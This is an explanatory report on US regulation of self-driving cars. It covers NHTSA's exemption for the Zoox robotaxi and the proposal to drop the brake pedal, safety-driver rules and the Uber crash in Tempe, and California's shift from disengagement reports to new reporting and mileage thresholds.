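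Many other standards rested on similar assumptions. NHTSA sought comments on them in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), and in 2022 it finished the first large set of changes. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the 2022 rule amended 13 standards on protecting people in a crash and introduced a definition of "manually operated driving controls" that later proposals have used. The rule removed the reference to the driver's position but kept the level of protection, so the left front seat of a car without a steering wheel counts as a passenger seat and needs the protection that a front passenger would get.

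The rule did not cover the parts a person uses to drive. NHTSA only began proposing changes to the rules for several of those parts in 2026. The law firm Covington (2026) describes proposals to exempt cars without manual controls from the standards on gear displays and on windscreen wiping and defrosting, since nobody needs to look through the glass to drive. Another proposal deals with the tyre information label, which must go on the "driver's side", because these cars have no such side.

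### Exemptions and the Zoox robotaxi

A manufacturer that cannot wait for a standard to change can apply for an exemption. One route, the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, covers research and demonstrations but doesn't let a company charge for rides. The commercial route, Part 555, generally requires NHTSA to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. This route is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year.

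The exemption works as an equivalency clause. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, obtained one in 2020, but its vehicle carried no people. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, requested an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received it, according to InsideEVs.

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, first tried to do without an exemption from the federal standards. Its robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and no manual controls, and in 2022 the company certified that the vehicle met those standards. NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim, as Just Auto reported. The agency closed the investigation in 2025 when it granted Zoox a demonstration exemption, on condition that the company remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the standards. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption that September.

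NHTSA announced its approval of Zoox's exemption on 30 July 2026. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, according to the notice from NHTSA (2026). The standards concern windscreen defrosting, windscreen wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing, interior impacts and crash protection. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. That makes at most 5,000 in total. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gave the limit as 2,500 over the whole two years, but NHTSA's figure is annual.

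The exemption requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep all its remote operators in the United States, and it bars Zoox from selling the vehicles to the public (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the technology matures. Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge fares.

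NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the systems in Zoox's vehicle exceeded the performance required of a compliant car, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". NHTSA knows how to test the systems covered by those requirements, such as braking and crash protection. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, so the agency is relying on reports, permission granted in stages and its power to withdraw the exemption. Zoox is exempt from several equipment rules, but NHTSA supervises it more closely than a company whose driverless cars still have pedals.

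NHTSA received more than a hundred comments before it decided. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability organisations supported Zoox, while organised labour opposed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, welcomed the removal of requirements meant for human drivers but worried that oversight designed to "evolve as Zoox's technology advances" would favour the first company to get an exemption. Exemptions carry that risk because the agency negotiates conditions around one design, whereas any manufacturer can use an amended standard.

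### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to change the brake standard. A car without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal or a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The car's onboard systems would have to activate the brakes, which would rule out a design that can brake only on a signal from outside the car. Cars that keep manual controls would still need the pedal.

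NHTSA's proposal would keep the required stopping distances the same. For a car without a brake pedal, the measurement would start when the electronic braking command is sent, as Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes. The proposal would also require the brake warning light to be visible from every seat, so that passengers could decide whether to keep using the car.

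NHTSA proposed to loosen one equipment rule for all cars. Parking brakes must currently work by friction, a requirement that dates from when they doubled as emergency brakes. The proposal would allow other mechanisms, provided that the brake can hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes and stays engaged by mechanical means alone. The last condition still restricts the design, but the risk behind it remains, since an electric brake might release if the power failed.

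The proposal leaves two gaps. The first is that it does not cover when a car should brake. A car could stop within 70 metres on a test track and still fail to brake for a pedestrian, and NHTSA acknowledges that the standard does not address whether the brakes work "appropriately given a specific driving scenario". Human drivers used to decide when to brake, and state licensing tests roughly checked their judgement. NHTSA is developing separate performance requirements for driving.

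The second gap is how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, and how the car should respond. NHTSA says in a footnote that it "is taking no position at this time" on either question. Google's 2014 prototype had a stop button, but no federal standard would require one. For now the agency intends to rely on its power to order recalls for safety defects.

NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for comments on the proposal from 27 July to 26 August at a law firm's request. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the pedal is still required in any car without an exemption.

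The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run state licensing and vehicle enforcement, objected to removing manual brake controls because police and fire crews use them to handle vehicles in emergencies. AAMVA (2026) asked NHTSA to settle how passengers could stop a car before it removed the pedal requirement. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. It wanted minimum standards and tests in place before driverless cars used the roads, and opposed amending old standards to accommodate untested technology.

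The unions object mainly to the order of the changes. NHTSA can delete a pedal requirement in a year or two, but a testable standard for driving will take longer, and in the meantime cars can operate under neither. Keeping the pedal wouldn't fill that gap, though. Waymo's cars have pedals, but the pedals don't make the software drive any better when the front seats are empty. AAMVA's objection is harder to dismiss, because AAMVA identifies a use for the pedal even in a car without a driver.

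The same day, NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have offered companies a route to exemptions in return for more reporting. Carmakers thought the reporting too burdensome to be worthwhile, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory.

### The switch comes back as a function

California dealt differently with the problem that AAMVA raised. When a driverless car stops in front of a fire engine, nobody inside can move it, and a dashboard switch may be useless. AB 1777, which became law in September 2024, requires that the company's remote staff be able to immobilise a car and that emergency responders be able to get it moved. Manufacturers had until July 2026 to comply.

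A May 2024 version of the California Legislature's bill *Autonomous vehicles* (2024) gave the remote operator the power to disable the car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directed. It did not require a switch, a steering wheel or any other particular control for these tasks. A company with ordinary cars could let a firefighter get in and drive, while one with cars like Zoox's could move them remotely or give responders some other means of control.

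Unlike the 2012 disengage switch, these powers are for situations in which nobody in the car can take over. They depend on a communication link and on a staff member answering, and either could fail during a large emergency. The bill therefore also required equipment, including a two-way voice device in each car, and set deadlines for responding. The drafting was again loose, because the bill joined the three powers with "or". Under a literal reading, a company whose staff could disable a car but not move it might have complied, even if the car was blocking a fire station.

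The bill reprinted the 2012 requirements for public use alongside the new ones. The older requirements still called for a disengage mechanism "easily accessible to the operator" and for takeover by means such as the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. If nobody is in the driver's seat, California treats the person who starts the automation as the operator, who may be in an office miles away. Waymo's cars can satisfy the old wording because they have these controls. Zoox's have none, so the DMV may have to interpret the clause loosely or the legislature may have to amend it.

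### How long the rules lasted and what they cost

The table measures each rule against the arrival of Google's prototype in 2014 as well as its own starting date.

| Rule | Start | What happened to it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada: disengage switch on every test car | 2012 | Legislature limited it to Level 3 cars in 2017 | About 5 years |
| Nevada: much of the 2012 code | 2012 | Department repealed it in 2019 | 7 years |
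| California: driver and controls for all public use | Draft only, 2015 | Department dropped it in 2016 | Less than a year, never in force |
| California: takeover by brake, accelerator or steering wheel | 2012 | Still in the statute in 2024 | At least 12 years |
| Federal: crash protection based on the driver's position | Before 2014 | NHTSA amended it in 2022 | 8 years after the prototype |
| Federal: foot control for brakes | 1995 | In force, with an exemption for Zoox and a proposal to amend it | 31 years, 12 of them after the prototype |

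Nevada's switch rule became outdated quickly but probably cost very little. A switch is a cheap part, test cars with safety drivers needed one anyway, and the legislature changed the law eight years before Zoox began offering rides to the public in Las Vegas. California's 2015 draft led to some lobbying by Google and some uncertainty for the company, but the department abandoned it before any company had a driverless service ready to sell.

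The federal pedal rule was a bigger burden. Zoox waited about ten months after applying for its commercial exemption, and it got permission to charge for rides about four years after it tried to certify the vehicle. It would have spent some of that time developing the software anyway. The lost fares were small compared with the $1.2 billion Amazon paid for Zoox. More than half a million people have ridden in Zoox vehicles, so at an assumed $15 each, free rides cost the company roughly $7.5 million.

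Delay and limits on scale probably matter more than fares. Zoox had 105 vehicles in July 2026, far below the annual cap of 2,500, but Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year. If it succeeds, the cap would keep three-quarters of the factory's output off the road until NHTSA changes the standards. General Motors shelved Cruise's Origin in 2024 and partly blamed regulatory uncertainty, but Cruise was also in serious trouble over a crash, so the pedal rule was at most part of the reason.

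Nevada's switch requirement was easier to change than the federal rules on parts such as pedals. Nevada could amend its requirement in a single legislative session, and few companies depended on it. NHTSA had to find where dozens of provisions assumed a driver, devise a new test for each one and take every change through public comment. Meanwhile, manufacturers could not legally sell a car that left out a required part. The difference had little to do with how specific the rules were, since a switch and a pedal are equally specific.

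## Did requiring a safety driver make testing safe?

All of the early state laws required a person to supervise a test car, so that a trained driver could take over if the software made a mistake. This works only if a person can watch a machine that drives well nearly all the time, notice its rare mistakes, and react before the car hits something.

### How well people watch a machine that rarely fails

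Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people can keep watching for hazards. Twenty-two young adults sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and pressed a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously at an intersection, which the automation could not detect. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and found the task stressful. Electronics360 reported that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% in another 40-minute experiment with 60 drivers.

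Some of this decline may come from long drives in general. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, note that simulator studies have found no major overall difference between manual and partly automated driving, although in one comparison performance fell further with automation. In their own experiment, 48 people drove through a simulated town. Most reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when driving manually, but they were more likely to react only afterwards when the automation was on.

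Even a driver who is looking at the hazard may not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they had not understood that they needed to act, which a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected.

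Reaction times also vary widely. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 180 feet. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds in experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without one. In most of these studies the car warned the driver to take over, so the results are less informative about failures that the software does not detect.

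Most participants in such experiments are ordinary drivers, and trained safety drivers may do better. But a safety driver's shift lasts much longer than 40 minutes.

Victor and colleagues describe an "irony of automation", in which people pay less attention to a system the better it works. As an invented example, suppose early software needs the driver to step in once every 100 miles, and the driver misses 1 in 100 of these failures. One failure then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If better software fails only once every 1,000 miles but the driver now misses 1 failure in 10, the rate of uncorrected failures is the same. The software could therefore become ten times better without making the tests any safer.

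### Uber's dispute with California

On 14 December 2016 Uber launched a fleet of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. The same day, California's DMV ordered it to stop (Fortune, *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Uber was still refusing two days later (Fortune, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016).

The dispute was over SB 1298's definition of autonomous technology as technology that could drive a car without a person's active control or monitoring. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, Uber argued that its cars fell outside this definition because they needed an operator in the driver's seat.

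Uber's reading had some basis in the wording, but it would have made the testing rules almost meaningless. If a car that needed a human monitor did not count as autonomous, the rules would not have applied to early prototypes, which needed supervision most.

CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016) reports that the department revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars on 21 December because they were not marked as test vehicles, and invited the company to apply for a permit. Uber decided to move the cars to Arizona, which welcomed them "with open arms", according to Auto Rental News' *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016).

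Arizona presented its lack of requirements as an advantage. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) said testing needed "no special permits or licensing". The governor's 2015 executive order did include a staffing rule, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* summarises as requiring a licensed employee, contractor or other authorised person to monitor and operate the vehicle. But that person could be outside the car. The order also did not tell the state to require applications, so Arizona had no routine way to check how a company trained or supervised its operators.

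### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage. The table draws on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

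| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
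| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do so.

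Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. If, after that second, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle such an emergency, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The car had a disengage control, a recorder and an alert, much as Nevada had required in 2012. The recorder helped investigators explain the crash. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to use the disengage control.

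The operator also met the obvious requirements for the job. She had a valid licence, had completed Uber's three-week training programme and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Her two speeding violations in the three years before she joined Uber might have disqualified her under California's limit on violation points, but the NTSB found that her driving experience was not a factor in the crash.

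The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Going by Zhang and colleagues' average for urgent situations, that would often have been enough time, but a slower driver might still have hit Herzberg.

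Uber could have noticed the problem, because its cars had cameras facing the operator. But supervisors rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

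Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

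The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

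### Would a second person have prevented the crash?

Uber used two people in each car until autumn 2017. It cut this to one after installing a tablet that made unusual events easier to record, and the smaller crew let it run more cars. Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019).

Nevada's 2012 rules normally required two people, both watching for faults. A second person in Tempe might have seen Herzberg and shouted. The operator might also have been less willing to watch television beside a colleague. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

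However, Uber's second operators had used a laptop to record events, so a second operator in the car could have been looking at the screen. One who saw Herzberg would have had to warn the driver, who would then have had to look up, understand the warning and brake within a few seconds. Nevada's department could also waive the two-person rule, which might no longer have applied after the state's 2017 law.

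Nobody can be sure whether a second person in the car would have prevented the crash. Estimating the effect of a second person would require crash and near-miss rates for one-person and two-person crews using similar software on similar roads. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, but the NTSB did not separate them by crew size. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car, so they provide little evidence of how well operators supervised the software. The NTSB found no comprehensive studies of whether state testing rules improved safety.

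Pennsylvania still saw value in a second operator. Its July 2018 guidance, which the crash strongly influenced, asked companies testing above 25 miles per hour to use two people or give a single operator enhanced training. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one and used two operators.

Uber returned to the roads in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber addressed several weaknesses at once, even a perfect safety record afterwards would not have shown how much the second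 person contributed.

### What replaced the person in the car

Most of the states that wrote the first laws had begun to drop the safety driver requirement before the Tempe crash. In 2016, Florida stopped requiring a person in a test car, but the car had to be able to stop if the operator could not take over. That December, Michigan allowed testing with nobody inside if someone could monitor the car and take control, or if the car could reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Nevada followed in 2017 for Level 4 and 5 cars.

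Arizona's governor issued a new order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. A company testing with nobody inside had to state in writing that its cars complied with federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and met registration, licensing and insurance requirements. Digital Watch's *Arizona and California allow fully autonomous cars on public roads* also lists compliance with traffic law as a condition. The company had 60 days from the start of testing to submit its statement, and the state had no process for checking whether it was true.

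Arizona did not require a company to submit anything if it tested with a person in the car, so Uber had not. The state in effect treated the operator's presence as enough protection. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. Arizona had not done so by November 2019. In 2021 it put much of the 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

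California's April 2018 rules for driverless cars took effect about two weeks after the crash, but the state had approved them in February. Besides the remote link and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition, they required:

- training for the remote operator, and continuous monitoring of the car's status
- a plan telling police and firefighters how to contact the company, disengage the automation and move the car safely
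- the company's certification that the car could drive without a person inside, at Level 4 or 5
- earlier testing under controlled conditions that closely matched the places where the company planned to operate
- written notice to local authorities before driverless testing

The remote operator did not need to be able to steer. A connection may be too slow for someone in an office to prevent a sudden collision, and people watching screens can lose concentration too. Remote staff are more useful once a car has stopped or its software cannot determine how to proceed. The car itself therefore has to handle emergencies like the one in Tempe, and the company has to be right when it certifies that it can.

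California kept its permit for testing with a driver when it added one for testing without. By January 2019 it had issued 62 permits of the first kind and only one of the second, to Waymo. The change in the law did not lead companies to remove their safety drivers right away.

### Safety and jobs in the argument over trucks

California's early rules excluded heavy vehicles. In 2023 the legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The bill would also have required the department to report on safety and employment before the state could consider removing the operator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law gave the department enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024.

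Supporters of the bills, including the Teamsters union, argued that a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and needs more room to stop than a car. They also said a person aboard can deal with a burst tyre, shifting cargo or a breakdown, and can help police at the scene of a crash. Opponents replied that automation does not get tired or drunk, and that the department could set conditions as evidence accumulated. Hours on a quiet motorway are much like the conditions in which people stop noticing hazards, so the vigilance experiments weaken the case for relying on an operator to prevent sudden collisions, but not the case for having someone there after a breakdown.

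Protecting employment is a separate argument from safety for requiring an operator in trucks. Many truck drivers may not easily find other work at similar pay, and the requirement would protect at least some of their jobs or slow their loss. Companies argue that driverless trucks would lower freight costs, run for longer hours and do work that is hard to staff. A government could help drivers with retraining or income support without requiring a person in every truck.

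If the purpose of requiring a human operator is safety, the requirement should end once there is good evidence that trucks are at least as safe without one, but if the purpose is to protect jobs, better safety data would not be a reason to end it. AB 316 combined the two purposes by asking for a report on both, which would have made it hard to say what evidence should end the requirement.

In April 2026 California's DMV adopted rules that allow driverless heavy trucks. Companies must complete a required test mileage with a safety driver before they can test without one. AB 316 would instead have required a safety driver until the legislature had considered the department's report.

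Other places have continued to require a person in the vehicle or considered doing so. New York City's August 2025 permit for Waymo required a trained specialist behind the wheel. That year, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles, with support from the Teamsters.

A manufacturer can also ask for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks, although Texas law did not require one. Aurora said the observer would not drive.

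### Tesla's monitors

Tesla chose to put employees in its cars as monitors when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. They usually sat in the front passenger seat, where they could order the car to stop but could not easily steer or reach the pedals. This can help when a car is moving slowly or is about to do something obviously wrong. It helps less when the safest response is to steer, and the monitor still has to notice the problem in time. Tesla later moved monitors to the driver's seat for trips that used motorways, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no monitor in the car.

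Tesla launched its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 with an employee in the driver's seat, supervising software that the company classed as driver assistance. Legally the employee was driving, so the service did not need a permit for driverless cars. Uber had made a similar argument in 2016, but it was testing a system meant to drive without supervision. The classification affects who must sit in the car. It also affects what the state can learn about a service, because California's disengagement reports cover autonomous test vehicles but not driver assistance.

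## Did the mileage, recorder and reporting rules show whether the cars were safe?

For about a decade, California's annual disengagement reports were the main public record of how self-driving cars performed in tests. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog praised the DMV for publishing them, because the public had no other way to find out what was happening. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026 because it had decided that they revealed little about safety.

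### What counted as a disengagement

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted a takeover only if it followed a detected failure or was needed for safety. A detected failure is recorded in the car's logs, but someone had to judge whether safety required a takeover. Google said in its 2016 report that test drivers also took over to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic, and that it considered these takeovers outside the definition. Some manufacturers left out takeovers they thought were unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

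Google's first report covered 424,331 miles on public roads, mostly in suburbs around Mountain View, as Automotive Fleet reported. It listed 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. Technology failures caused 272 of them, and drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons, according to Consumer Watchdog. When the car gave an alert, Google's drivers took over in 0.84 seconds on average, much faster than the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' review. This suggests that trained drivers respond quickly to alerts, but it doesn't show how quickly they noticed mistakes that set off no alert.

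Delphi, a parts supplier, reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles for 2016, or one every 18 miles. The reasons it gave for them included construction zones, poor lane markings and lane changes in heavy traffic, which a company could largely avoid by testing on easier roads. Delphi's rate was nearly 300 times the lowest any company reported that year, but its cars were not necessarily 300 times as dangerous.

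Cautious testing could also make a company look worse. Suppose two companies use identical software. One tests in a busy city centre, tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and records 50 disengagements in 10,000 miles. The other tests on quiet roads, tells its drivers to wait and see, and records five over the same distance. The second company looks ten times better, although its drivers leave themselves less time to prevent a crash.

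### What researchers could learn from the reports

In two years of reports up to November 2019, Waymo and Cruise had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, Pony.ai about 0.2 and Zoox about 0.6, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that the lowest annual rate at any company fell from 0.195 per 1,000 miles in 2016 to 0.076 in 2019. The software almost certainly improved over those years, but the reports did not include how many miles the cars drove on each type of road, so some of the decline could have come from a move to easier roads.

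California collected each car's monthly mileage, so *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) was a little unfair to say that readers could not tell whether five disengagements had happened in 10 miles or 10,000. But a monthly average can hide a short stretch of road where the software fails repeatedly.

The written explanations were not much help either. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that the state set no standard categories of cause, so researchers devised their own. According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), one analysis of reports from 2017 to 2021 found that the descriptions were repetitive and often lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what had happened.

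Comparing disengagements with human crashes is not a sound way to judge the software, because a disengagement is not a crash and safety drivers were there to prevent accidents. Such comparisons can also give opposite answers. The best rate in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, while US cars had an estimated 4.7 crashes per million, which could suggest that the software was 16 times worse than a person. But an earlier study found only one accident for every 178 disengagements. At that ratio, 76 disengagements would imply about 0.4 accidents per million miles, less than a tenth of the human rate.

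The department's last annual release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out simulation, testing in other states and all commercial service. The lack of commercial data became a serious gap as Waymo grew. The company drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's briefing *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

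### What replaced the reports in 2026

The department first planned to expand disengagement reporting. Its 2024 *Request for Comments on AV Draft Regulations* proposed monthly reports, and CalBike's *Comments on Draft Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024) welcomed the chance to learn when an encounter with a cyclist led to a takeover. Manufacturers objected that drivers often took over for routine reasons, and the department accepted their argument in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

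That statement describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text was narrower. Part of the problem was therefore how companies applied the definition, and the department might have fixed that with clearer instructions.

The California DMV set out the new requirements in two documents titled *Order to Adopt*, one for testing and one for commercial deployment. The table shows the main reports and one way a company could improve each figure without making its cars safer.

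| Report | What a company must report | Which fleets | How a company could flatter the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and deployed Level 3 cars | Classify a takeover as precautionary |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves or drives it | Driverless tests, and deployed Level 4 and 5 cars | Leave the car waiting while remote staff advise it |
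| Hard braking | Braking above a set force on faster roads | Tests only | Limit how hard the car brakes |
| Mileage | All automated miles on public roads | Tests and deployment | Add easy miles, which lowers every rate |
| Crash | Any crash that the federal reporting order covers | Tests and deployment | Estimate damage just below the reporting threshold |

Some of these changes fix old problems. Companies must place each system failure in a standard category of cause and give its time and location. They must also report the failure regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened. Waymo has used such simulations to judge whether a collision would have followed if the driver had not taken over, for example in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Simulation is a reasonable research tool, but if companies could use it to choose which failures to report, what the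 regulator saw would depend on each company's own model.

The definition of a system failure may create a new gap, though. It requires a "malfunction", which can include degraded performance. If the software is running normally but misjudges a cyclist's path, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The new rule may therefore not cover a driver who takes over to avoid hitting the cyclist, which the old rule clearly did. Such takeovers are some of the most informative events in a test.

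San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 shows a similar problem with counting immobilisations. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to the company. Most of those stops might not count under the new definition, because the cars eventually completed their trips. A failed bill, State of California's *California AB 3061* (2024), would have counted any time a car could not continue driving for at least three minutes, however it got moving again. Even a complete count would need interpretation, because activists stopped some cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

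The hard-braking trigger is the most precise of the new measures. Operators of test fleets must report an event if a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the force of gravity) for at least half a second. The trigger applies only on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. The department narrowed it after companies argued that it would capture harmless or even good driving. As a result, operators don't have to report a car braking violently for a pedestrian on a 25-mile-per-hour street.

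A car may brake hard to avoid hitting someone or in response to nothing. The report helps to distinguish these cases because it must include the type of object that triggered the braking, or state that the system recognised none. But a company could reduce its count of hard-braking events by programming the car to brake less firmly. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber had limited emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and judging companies by this count could encourage the same choice.

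San Francisco's county transportation authority pointed out that the counts in all these reports mean little without the number of miles driven (SFCTA, 2025). The final rules require monthly mileage from test fleets and quarterly mileage from commercial ones. Several of the testing reports became compulsory only in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, so by December they could cover only a few months.

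### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose, generously, that a company's cars completed Nevada's 10,000 test miles without a crash. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of a clean record over *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, the true crash rate after 10,000 miles without a crash could still be 3 per 10,000 miles, or 300 per million.

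California's 2026 rules set higher thresholds. A company needs 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test an ordinary car without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before commercial service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a driver and 500,000 without. Up to 400,000 of those miles at each stage can come from other states. The table assumes no crashes and uses the estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for US cars and a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

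| Test | Miles | Upper bound on crashes per million miles | Compared with the US crash rate | Upper bound on deaths, compared with the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2012 | 10,000 | 300 | 64 times | 27,500 times |
| California car, with a driver | 50,000 | 60 | 13 times | 5,500 times |
| California truck, with a driver | 500,000 | 6 | 1.3 times | 550 times |
| California truck, both stages | 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.6 times | 275 times |

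The last row is too favourable. It counts miles with a safety driver the same as miles without one, although the driver may have prevented crashes, and it relies on no software change having affected safety. Heavy trucks also have different crash rates from cars.

These thresholds are useful for screening out bad systems. A car that crashes once every 10,000 miles would have less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. But problems arise when officials or the public treat the threshold as evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. The department doesn't appear to have calculated the numbers to show this. It left them blank in its 2024 draft and asked the public to suggest figures. SFCTA (2024) suggested that the department could also use this approach for other safety standards.

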